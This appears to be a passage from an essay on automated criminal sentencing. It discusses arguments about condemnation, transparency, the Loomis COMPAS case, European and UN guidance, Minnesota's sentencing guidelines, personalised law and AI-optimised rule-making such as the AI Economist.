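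Taylor also mentions Tommie Shelby's view that a state complicit in the crimes it punishes may have no standing to condemn them. If so, Judy's sentences have the same defect as Joe's. Taylor replies that keeping public officials in control would at least make the hypocrisy easier to see.

### Doubts about the argument

A reply in the same journal questions whether the sentencing process needs to condemn at all. The court has already condemned B by convicting him, and imprisoning him will condemn him too. Anyone who values condemnation for its effects on victims would need evidence that the sentencing process adds to those effects, and Taylor offers none. If the aim is instead to give B the censure he deserves, and two years in prison expresses that censure, the court only has to impose that sentence. Even if the process adds something, faster or more consistent sentencing might be worth more.

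A further point in the reply is that Joe could follow a program and still condemn people, because he knows what B did and can disapprove of it. Judges probably feel very little about most petty thefts, yet their sentences still seem to condemn. Many American judges opposed three-strikes laws, so the sentences those laws required did not reflect those judges' own values. Some countries set a fixed fine for minor shoplifting, which leaves the judge nothing to work out. If all these sentences condemn, a judge can condemn an offender without having chosen the sentence.

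The reply's last example is a president who apologises to a minority that the state has mistreated. Officials use an algorithm to calculate the compensation because the sums are complicated. The apology still seems genuine, so according to the reply, there is no reason why a calculated sentence should make a condemnation less genuine.

### A judge who reads out someone else's sentence

Suppose Judge Judy decides that B should serve 24 months, writes down her reasons and then falls ill. A colleague who knows nothing about the case reads B the sentence. Hardly anyone would say that the court had failed to condemn B. Taylor could agree, because Judy is still the author of the sentence.

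The 24 months could instead come from a table of points that a public commission wrote and published. American federal judges were in nearly this position when their guidelines were binding. Taylor's principle allows sentencing from such a table, since the commissioners are public officials who could explain why burglary at night adds four months.

In a third version, the figure comes from a company's secret program, trained on past sentences. B's lawyer asks why it is 24 months and not 18. The judge does not know, the company will not say, and perhaps nobody there could explain it. On Taylor's view the court has not condemned B, but on the reply's view it has, because he, the householder and the public all understand the sentence as condemnation.

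The apology example only partly supports the reply. A president can apologise in full before anyone calculates the compensation, but the length of a prison sentence is part of the message. By giving B 24 months, the court tells him that his burglary was worse than one that got 12. If nobody can say what made it worse, Joe can condemn B for doing wrong but can't defend the degree of condemnation. The same would be true of a judge who chose 24 months without giving reasons, so the problem is the lack of explanation rather than the use of a machine.

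The argument is also weak for the least serious offences. English ministers may one day let software deal with unpaid tram fares, for example. Not paying a fare is more like a parking violation than a burglary, and few passengers would feel they had lost anything if nobody condemned them for it.

### Access, reasons and responsibility

People who call for transparent sentencing programs may be asking for any of three things: access to the method (such as the program's code and the weight it gives each fact), a reason that the defendant can contest, or a person who answers for the outcome. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles for responsible and fair use of AI in courts and tribunals*, written for an Australian state, similarly lists transparency, contestability and accountability under separate headings.

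B could have any of these without the others. A neural network's developers could publish every number in it, and B's lawyer would still have no idea why it gave B 24 months. A company could keep its code secret but tell B that two months of his sentence are for an earlier theft, and he could reply that the theft was 15 years ago. A judge could accept full responsibility for following a program that she does not understand. The table shows what B would get under four arrangements.

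| Arrangement | Access to the method | A reason to contest | Who answers for the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge decides alone and gives reasons | No | Yes | The judge |
| A court automatically applies a published table of points | Yes | Yes | The officials who wrote the table |
| A court automatically applies a published neural network | Yes, but B could not follow it | No | Nobody who could explain it |
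| A judge consults a secret risk score and gives other reasons | No | Yes, except for the score | The judge |

Defenders of algorithms often answer the demand for transparency by pointing out that human judges are opaque too. Donohue, for example, compares federal judges to black boxes. Nobody can inspect what happens in a judge's brain, and judges may omit from their stated reasons what really influenced them, as they seem to have done in the war-crimes experiment.

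This argument addresses only the demand for access to the method. If B has no right to inspect Judy's brain, a sentence can be fair without such access. But a court can publish a program's weights, which it cannot do for a judge, so it may be reasonable to expect more access to the program's method.

The argument does not show that B can do without reasons. Suppose Judy says she gave him 24 months because he broke in at night, when her real reason was that she disliked his manner. An appeal court can still ask whether a night-time burglary justifies 24 months, and reduce the sentence if it doesn't. Her stated reason limits what she can do even when it is false. A language model can write plausible reasons for almost any sentence. Those reasons could also limit what it can do and be of use to B, but only if his sentence is set aside when he refutes them.

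The argument also does not remove the need for someone to answer for the result. An appeal court or the public can still question a judge whose thinking is mysterious. With software, the judge, the supplier and the officials who bought it can each refer B to one of the others.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known court decision on these questions upheld a sentence for which the judge had used a secret risk score. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. Loomis said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three under an arrangement that still let the judge consider them.

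In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Bradley (2016) recounted that Loomis's presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high-risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge to use them. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. The two sentences came to six years in prison and five years of supervision, out of a possible 17 and a half years.

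Loomis argued that using COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, in three ways.

Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of the information in his COMPAS report because Northpointe, the tool's developer, treated its method as a trade secret. He relied on an earlier case in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not seen. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, and that he could check its 21 questions and answers about his record and argue that his scores were wrong.

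Loomis could dispute whether police had arrested him 12 times, but not how much 12 arrests should add to his score. His expert witness testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS had compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

*The score described a group, not him.* According to the state's own guidance, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would get a medium or high score for violence even if he had never been violent. The court accepted that a sentence based mainly on such a score might be unconstitutional, but thought the score could help a judge reach an individual sentence when considered alongside other information. Under the guidance, corrections staff were expected to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

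COMPAS took Loomis's sex into account, but the two sides disagreed about how. Loomis said that the tool counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with other men. The court held that using sex made the forecasts more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him. Loomis had not argued that the practice violated his separate constitutional right to equal protection.

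### What the court allowed

The court ruled 7–0 against Loomis, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). It allowed judges to consider COMPAS when deciding whether to divert low-risk offenders from prison, whether someone could be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to impose. But judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Even in decisions about supervision, the score may not be the deciding factor, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence.

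These rules are hard to apply together. A judge who diverts B from prison because of his low score has used the score to decide whether to imprison him. If she refuses to divert A because his score is high, A goes to prison partly because of COMPAS, which the rules forbid. The court may have wanted the scores to work only in an offender's favour, but when a community programme has a limited number of places, a judge who gives one to an offender because of his low score disadvantages the others who need a place.

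The court also required every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment to warn the judge that:

- the developer keeps secret how the tool weighs different factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies suggest that the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's population, and it needs regular monitoring and updating;
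- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warnings give judges reasons to be cautious but no way to correct the score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk of minority offenders does not know whether to treat a nine as an eight or as a five.

Two members of the court wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, because reliance would violate due process. It is difficult for others to tell which a judge has done, since a judge who relied on a score can list the same other reasons as one who only considered it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also disclosed that her colleagues had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's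 offer to submit a brief, although Abrahamson wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get".

The decision is a weaker endorsement of risk scores than it first appears. The Supreme Court approved the use of COMPAS while accepting the sentencing judge's later statement that he would have given exactly the same sentence without it. Of the three things people want from transparency, Loomis did not get access to the method and could contest the score only in part. The court relied mainly on the third, a judge who took responsibility for the sentence and gave reasons for it other than the score.

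### Binding law in Europe

The European Union's AI Act does not expressly ban automated sentencing. It regulates AI mainly by level of risk, and systems that help judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case, are high-risk. Such systems must meet strict requirements but are not prohibited (CEPEJ, *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts*, 2025). A program that recommended 24 months for B would ordinarily be high-risk.

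The Act is written on the assumption that the system will assist a judge. Its preamble says that AI should not replace judges' decision-making, but a preamble guides how courts read a law and does not itself create duties. The Act prohibits systems that predict crime only where the prediction is based solely on profiling someone or assessing their personality, so it does not ban every risk score. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. A European court that adopted a sentence recommender in late 2026 would not yet have to meet them, though other laws would still apply.

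The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Sixteen countries, including several outside Europe, had signed it by July 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, a report to the United Nations (Satterthwaite, 2025). Article 4 requires the parties to ensure that uses of AI are consistent with human rights. Article 5 requires them to try to prevent AI from undermining democratic institutions, including judicial independence and access to justice. Neither article mentions sentencing, so automated sentencing would violate the treaty only if it violated one of these wider principles. A government could argue that a well-tested program with a right of appeal did not.

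In 2019 France became the first country to outlaw the use of analytics to predict how individual judges will rule. The ban protects judges from litigants who shop for a favourable court, but such a law could also obstruct research on disparity between judges.

### Guidance and the claim to a human judge

Official guidance is stricter than the binding law. In December 2025, CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, adopted guidelines on generative AI, which includes language models. Where someone may lose his liberty, CEPEJ calls for "full human judicial intervention" and limits AI to technical support. A court that followed the guidelines could not let a language model send B to prison, though it could use one to transcribe his hearing. The guidelines are less strict about money, and suggest standardised administrative fines as one area for pilot projects.

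CEPEJ also tries to protect judges who disagree with a system's recommendations. It says that the recommendations should never bind judges, that judges should be able to opt out of receiving them, and that nobody should require judges to justify departing from them. China's deviation alerts would not meet the last condition. European courts may not yet use many systems that these conditions would restrict. In October 2025, CEPEJ surveyed its network of court technology contacts. Of the 33 who replied, 46% said that their courts used generative AI, but none mentioned using it to make numerical estimates of outcomes.

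UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, issued its own guidelines for courts in December 2025. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that they contain 15 principles and emphasise human oversight and auditability. According to Rath (2025), they advise judges not to delegate any part of their mandate. Read literally, this advice rules out automated sentencing and perhaps Judge Joe. But the guidelines are a benchmark for national rules, not law, and many courts have no rules of their own. In a 2023 UNESCO survey that Satterthwaite cites, up to 44% of people working in justice systems had used AI at work, but only 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines on it.

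Satterthwaite, the UN's independent expert on judges and lawyers, makes the strongest claim. She argues that the right to a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, guaranteed by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires access to a human judge. The committee that interprets the treaty regards the right to such a hearing as absolute. If Satterthwaite is correct, a state that is party to the treaty may not force any defendant to accept automated sentencing, however good the program is.

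Her second step is open to challenge. The treaty requires a tribunal to be independent and impartial, but does not state that it must be human. Its drafters in the 1960s had no reason to specify this, so the omission is weak evidence for either side. She points out that governments and companies can influence a program through its design and training, and that a judge may be unable to explain the program's decisions. These are good reasons to distrust current systems, but they would not apply to a program that was open, explained its sentences and was free from outside control. To exclude that program as well, she needs something like the argument from condemnation, or the idea that a person facing prison should be able to make his case to someone who can understand it. Her report is also an expert's opinion and does not bind any state.

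She objects to requiring people to give up a human decision, even in small cases. English law would probably satisfy her on minor offences, because automatic online conviction is optional and a passenger who preferred a magistrate could ask for one.

A right to a human judge would not guarantee B a judge with discretion over his sentence. Mandatory sentences already require judges to pass terms they may think wrong, and none of these texts expressly forbids such sentences. A legislature could use a computer to calculate the right term for every kind of burglary, write the results into a statute and leave judges to announce them. B would then have a human judge, a published method and a legislature to hold responsible, but nobody in the courtroom could change his 24-month sentence.

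## Using optimisation to write the rules

A legislature that used a computer to calculate the right term for every kind of burglary would be optimising a rule rather than individual sentences. The computer would calculate the terms before anyone had committed the crimes they covered, and legislators could read and change them.

### Choosing a rule for everyone

A system that writes rules looks for the best rule *r*, where *r(x)* is the sentence for any case with facts *x*, while a system that decides single cases looks only for the best sentence *s* on the facts of one case, such as "B gets 24 months". Part of a rule might be "18 months for burglary, plus four months if it happened at night". The rule-writing system chooses *r* to maximise *F(r)*, which measures what happens when courts apply *r* to everyone.

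Some aims, such as deterrence, are much better suited to rules than to individual cases. A limit on the prison population also has to apply to rules, because the population depends on many sentences combined.

A rule exists before the cases it governs, so a legislature can publish it, hold hearings and vote. Legislators debating the burglary rule have never heard of A or B, so they cannot favour either personally. They do not need to understand how the computer found the rule, as long as they can read the rule and see whom it would send to prison.

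### Minnesota's prison beds

In 1978 Minnesota's legislature created a commission to write sentencing guidelines and told it to consider current practice and the capacity of the state's prisons and jails. The Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *Report to the Legislature* (1980) explains that the members treated capacity as a constraint, meaning that their guidelines should not produce more prisoners than the state's 2,072 prison beds could hold.

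The commission studied 2,339 convicted felons and 847 released prisoners to learn what judges and the parole board had been doing. To rank crimes by seriousness, each member sorted 104 cards that each described one offence. The members then argued about their differences and divided the final ranking into ten levels. They combined these levels with the offender's criminal record in a grid, and drew a line across it to separate cases that would normally lead to prison from those that would not.

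The slope of the line reflected a theory of punishment. With a flat line, who goes to prison depends largely on the seriousness of the crime, as desert theories require. A steep line gives more weight to the offender's record, which suits incapacitation. The commission used a $7,500 grant to develop a computer model that projected the number of prisoners under each option. The projections ruled out a line based heavily on desert, because it would have sent more people to prison than the prisons could hold. Several other lines were feasible, and the members chose among them on principle. Capacity had more influence on the length of sentences than on the choice of line.

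If nothing else changes, the number of prisoners settles at the number of people sent to prison each year multiplied by the average years they serve. Suppose a state has 2,000 beds, and each year its courts imprison 1,000 burglars for one year and 250 robbers for four. The burglars fill 1,000 beds and the robbers fill the other 1,000. Adding a year to each robber's term would require 250 more beds. To stay within capacity, the commission could cut burglars' terms from twelve months to nine, a trade-off that a judge sentencing one robber never has to make.

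A ranking of crimes does not determine how severe the punishments should be, so Minnesota's commission had to set the scale some other way. It used prison capacity to limit the total amount of imprisonment and the grid to distribute it. This method was workable, but it did not morally justify the severity of the sentences, because nobody deserves a shorter sentence just because the prisons are full. With twice as many beds, the same method would have permitted much longer sentences for the same crimes.

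The model projected an average of 1,908 to 1,983 prisoners, leaving a margin of about 5%. It also projected that people convicted of crimes against the person would rise from 58% to 74% of prisoners over five years. It made no allowance for changes in the crime rate or in bargaining over charges, and the commission warned that a major change in either would make the projections inaccurate.

The commission delivered the guidelines on 1 January 1980. They were to take effect on 1 May unless the legislature decided otherwise, so they did not need a vote in favour.

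The capacity limit bound the commission but not later legislatures. MinnPost (2015) reported that harsher penalties had contributed significantly to growth that pushed the prison population over capacity. A 2001 law that made some repeat drunk driving a felony required 683 beds, and tougher penalties for assault, stalking and other offences in 2006 and 2007 required another 411. According to MPR News' *Few gun offenders draw minimum sentences* (2015), changes in the law had forced the state to add nearly 3,000 beds, more than its total prison capacity in 1980. A legislature that wanted the limit to last would have to apply it to its own bills, for example by not voting on a longer sentence until it had found the beds or shortened another sentence.

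### Rules for particular situations

Minnesota's grid put very different burglaries in the same box. Lawyers have long thought that any rule will treat some different cases alike. The alternative is a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, which can fit any situation but leaves people unsure what it requires. Montana once replaced a numerical speed limit with such a standard, but its Supreme Court struck the law down because it gave drivers too little notice of their obligations, according to Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*.

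In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2015), Casey and Niblett predict that technology will make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would turn it into a catalogue of specific commands, or "micro-directives". For example, a car could show its driver the legal speed for the current road, weather and time of day. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) gives the example of takedown notices, which are already used under American copyright law to demand that a website remove particular material.

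In sentencing, the directive would go to the court. One entry might prescribe 18 months for a night-time burglary by a 20-year-old with one earlier theft, and another might prescribe 14 if the house was empty. Twenty yes-or-no facts would produce 1,048,576 entries, one for each combination. No legislature could debate a million sentences, so its members would in effect vote on the goal and rely on the machine to set the sentences. A vote on the rules therefore means less as the rules become more detailed.

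### Rules for particular people

In *Personalized Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021) would also let rules vary with the person. Dangerous drivers might have lower speed limits, for example, and criminal fines might rise with income. For criminal law, they consider varying the rules by how much an offender gains from the crime and how likely the police are to detect it.

Under Becker's model of deterrence, the chance of detection could affect the sentence. Suppose burglars like A have a 20% chance of conviction, while those like B plan more carefully and have a 10% chance. For both to face an expected sanction of 2.4 months, A's sentence must be 12 months and B's must be 24. The table compares these sentences with those calculated earlier for other goals.

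| Goal of the personalised rule | A's sentence, in months | B's sentence, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Match the sentence to blame | 18 | 24 |
| Give both men the same expected sanction | 12 | 24 |
| Hold each man while the harm averted exceeds the cost | 42 | 0 |

A legislature cannot use personalisation to decide which row to choose. Some goals would also have surprising results. *The Case for Discriminatory Sentencing* argues on efficiency grounds that identical crimes may call for different sentences, and its model can explain harsher sanctions for celebrities and leaders as well as for repeat offenders. Under that model, B might get a longer sentence for the same burglary if he had once been a famous footballer.

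### Equality before the law

Ben-Shahar (2022), in *What Is Personalized Law?*, denies that different rules for different people are unequal. He quotes Justice Felix Frankfurter's remark that "there is no greater inequality than the equal treatment of unequals". In his view, a law that uses many facts about people treats them as individuals instead of lumping them into groups, as cruder laws do. He adds that the law must not classify people as more dangerous merely because of discriminatory policies towards them. It would be hard for a rule based on arrest records to meet that condition.

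Endicott, in *Law is Impersonal*, replies that the proposal mixes two ideas. The first is a parking fine that is higher for drivers with high incomes, which is still a general rule and may be a better one. The second is a payment that a machine calculates separately for each person from masses of data, which is not a general rule. Endicott thinks this payment would be arbitrary even without corruption, because the person would get no rationale except that the machine produced that figure.

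On this distinction, taking six months off the sentence of every burglar under 21 is a general rule, even though it helps A and not B. If a program used each man's spending, friendships and browsing history to produce 17.3 months for A and 25.1 for B, each would in effect have his own law. *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024) argues that uniform rules can protect minorities and help people detect injustice, while personalisation undercuts legal activism. If a rule is too harsh on every burglar, thousands of people have a shared reason to campaign against it, which they would lose if each sentence were personalised.

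Williams, in *Personalised Criminal Law*, points out that sentencing already comes close to what Ben-Shahar and Porat want. She distinguishes varying the law by people's capacities from varying it by their preferences. Criminal law has good reason to expect less of people who cannot meet a standard, but every reason to hold people to standards they would rather not meet. A's youth could justify a shorter sentence if he has less self-control than an older man, but his enjoyment of burglary could not. She also rejects the comparison with personalised medicine, because patients consent to treatment and doctors act in their interests, while a court may punish B against his will to benefit others.

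Hessick has serious reservations about making equal treatment a primary goal of punishment, because pursuing it will often make punishment less just, especially when the rules are fixed in advance. More detailed rules would partly answer this objection by distinguishing more cases, but they could not account for facts nobody foresaw.

### Fair notice

A burglar may know that burglary is a crime, but the sentence can deter him only if he also has some idea what it is. His lawyer must be able to check it afterwards. He can look up the sentence if a published rule sets it, but if it depends on hundreds of changing facts about him, it might be 16 months on Monday and 19 on Friday.

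The state could send each person an up-to-date figure for the sentence they would receive for burglary. This would present burglary as an option with a known penalty, and the people who most needed the warning might never open the message. Whatever method it used, the state would have to keep a copy of the rule and of A's data from the night of the offence. Otherwise, a later update could lengthen his sentence for something he had already done. Even if A had perfect notice, his neighbours would not know the usual sentence for burglary, so the public could no longer learn from the rule how seriously the law takes the offence.

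### How the AI Economist searches for a rule

Minnesota's commissioners devised a few options and used a computer to project the results. A computer can also search for the options itself. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to search for income tax policies in a simulated economy.

The economy is a small two-dimensional world with four or ten agents, which are simple programs that learn by trial and error. They gather stone and wood, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. Some earn more per house than others. Each agent tries to maximise its utility,

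*u = (C^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) − L*

where *C* is its coins, *L* is the labour it has done, and *η* sets how quickly extra coins lose value. Another program, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income band at the start of each of ten simulated years. The simulation then shares the revenue equally among the agents.

The planner's task is to choose tax rates *τ* that maximise

*W(τ, a\*(τ))*

where *W* is social welfare and *a\*(τ)* is what the agents do once they have adapted to those rates. The researchers tried two definitions of *W*. One was an average of the agents' utilities that gave more weight to low earners. The other was equality multiplied by productivity. Suppose three tax schedules give productivity of 100, 80 and 50, and equality of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their scores are 40, 48 and 40, so the planner chooses the middle one. If the objective were productivity alone, it would choose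 the first.

The search is difficult because agents change their behaviour whenever the planner changes the taxes, and the planner must then adapt again. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labour costs and taxes gradually, and let the agents practise under highly random tax rates before the planner began to optimise in earnest.

In a simple economy where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best taxes, the planner found nearly the same ones. In the more complex world, it did better than the formula. With four agents, it improved equality times productivity by over 12% and the weighted average of utilities by over 8%. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. The earlier paper *The AI Economist* (2020) stresses that every agent faced the same rates, so the planner was writing a general rule.

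In the four-agent world, the planner set its highest tax rates on middle incomes and its lowest on the bands just below and just above them. The researchers could not explain such schedules intuitively. A legislature could read this tax law easily without knowing why it was supposed to be the best one.

High earners in the simulation also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years so that more of it fell in low-rate bands, but the planner's taxes still outperformed the alternatives. Zheng and colleagues call their results a first step, not ready for use as real policy. In a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), they say they do not endorse using the policies learned in that simulation for actual policymaking.

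### What a penal version would need

A planner for sentencing would choose a schedule of punishments instead of taxes. Its simulation would need people who decide whether to offend, victims who decide whether to report, police who choose where to patrol, and prosecutors who choose charges. It would also need to model how prison affects people after release.

The least certain input is how potential offenders respond to longer sentences. Suppose courts convict 1,000 burglars a year for 10,000 burglaries, each burglary does £50,000 of harm, and a month in prison costs £4,000. A planner considers raising the term from 18 months to 24. If this deters 5% of burglaries, it averts £25 million of harm for £19.2 million in extra prison costs, so the planner raises the term. If it deters 1%, it averts £5 million of harm for about £23 million, so the planner leaves the term alone. (Both sums assume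 that convictions fall in proportion to burglaries, and ignore burglaries prevented by keeping offenders in prison for the extra months.) The research reviewed earlier favours low estimates of deterrence, but a planner would find an exact optimum under either assumption.

Even a good analysis of past data may not produce the right number. Saez's formula needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. A typical statistical analysis of the simulated economy gave about 0.87, but the formula led to the most welfare with a value of about 3. Much of the gap arose because the agents affected each other. When the highest earner faced a higher rate, it bought less stone and wood, and the poorest agents earned less. Offenders also affect each other, since imprisoning one drug dealer may create an opening for another.

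The simulated agents also learned the tax system from up to a billion training samples. A 20-year-old considering a burglary has had no such practice and may never have seen a sentencing guideline. Zheng and colleagues modelled only rational behaviour, although they say the framework could include agents with limited rationality.

Later research has kept to economic simulations. *Large Legislative Models* (2024), a paper on making AI policymaking more efficient, scored each policy by total social welfare over a whole simulated run. A sentencing planner would also need to measure results over a long period, because custody looks better over one year than over seven. The designers would still have to decide how heavily *F* should penalise an undeserved month in prison, because no simulation could determine that.

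### The United Arab Emirates' plan

The most ambitious government plan to use AI in lawmaking comes from the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*). The office is meant to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' daily effects, and use AI to suggest changes. The government expected the system to speed up legislation by as much as 70%.

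A UAE government white paper in January 2026 added a "digital twin", a live computer model of the country's regulatory system that would propose amendments and simulate their effects on the economy and society. The state news agency WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) reports that people would still make the decisions at every critical point.

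The system was still under development in November 2026. According to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said the government hoped to make it available in 2027 to legislators, legal specialists, and federal and local bodies. It would identify gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review.

These announcements do not mention sentencing or give an objective function. Al Hammadi said that the success of laws should be measured by their effect on people's quality of life. This is closer to an objective than the 70% target, because speed does not measure whether a law is good, and a faster process could leave less time for objections. Applying Al Hammadi's measure to burglary would also require deciding how much weight to give the quality of life of the householder, the taxpayer and the prisoner.

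### Adaptation and mistakes on a large scale

People can respond to a rule in ways that defeat its purpose. In the earlier example with 2,000 beds, suppose the legislature raises robbers' terms from four years to five, and the model projects that robbers will fill 1,250 beds, up from 1,000. Prosecutors who think five years is too harsh let 50 of the 250 robbers plead guilty to burglary, for which they serve one year. The robbers then fill only 1,050 beds. Two hundred of them serve a year longer than before, and 50 serve three years less. Prosecutors' choices had a similar influence under the US federal guidelines.

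Offenders can also adapt to the rules. If the law takes six months off the sentences of burglars under 21, an older burglar has a reason to send a younger partner through the window and wait in the van. Ben-Shahar and Porat devote a chapter to such manipulation, including people who pretend to have favourable characteristics. Police may concentrate on offences that carry longer terms, and anyone judged by recorded crime can change what gets recorded, as Goodhart's law predicts. A planner can account for these responses only if its simulation includes them.

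A mistaken objective does more damage in a binding rule than in one judge's decisions. One judge might give ten burglars six months too many each, but a rule with the same error would do this to every burglar sentenced in the state. If every court adopts the rule on the same day, researchers will have no similar courts without it for comparison.

Defenders of optimised rules can answer that legislatures can test them first. A state could introduce a new burglary rule in half its districts, chosen at random, and compare the results. The Emirates has a "regulations lab" for testing new technologies, and Al Hammadi said that commercial self-driving vehicles were operating after successful trials there. Sentencing is harder to pilot, because prisoners do not volunteer and the evidence takes years to collect. If a rule gives men like B 24 months and researchers follow them for two years after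 release, the first results take four years. The pilot would also give burglars in neighbouring districts different sentences for the same crime. That is easier to justify if the new rule only shortens sentences, since nobody would serve more than the existing law requires.

An expiry date forces legislators to look at the results, provided it allows enough time to produce them. A five-year limit would leave one year to analyse the burglary pilot and debate a replacement. Repeal is quicker, but politicians may avoid it for fear of looking soft on crime, and it cannot give back months already served. The repealing law should therefore state whether people still in prison under the old rule will get shorter sentences.

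Judges can provide an earlier warning if the law lets them depart from the rule. Minnesota's commission planned to collect data on every felony sentence and look for boxes in the grid where judges often departed from the recommended sentence, since the sentences there might be wrong. In 2015, when few gun offenders were getting the five-year minimum, its director told MPR News that this could be "a judicial vote against the mandatory minimum". If sentencing had been automated, every gun offender would have got five years, and the commission's data would have shown no sign of a problem.
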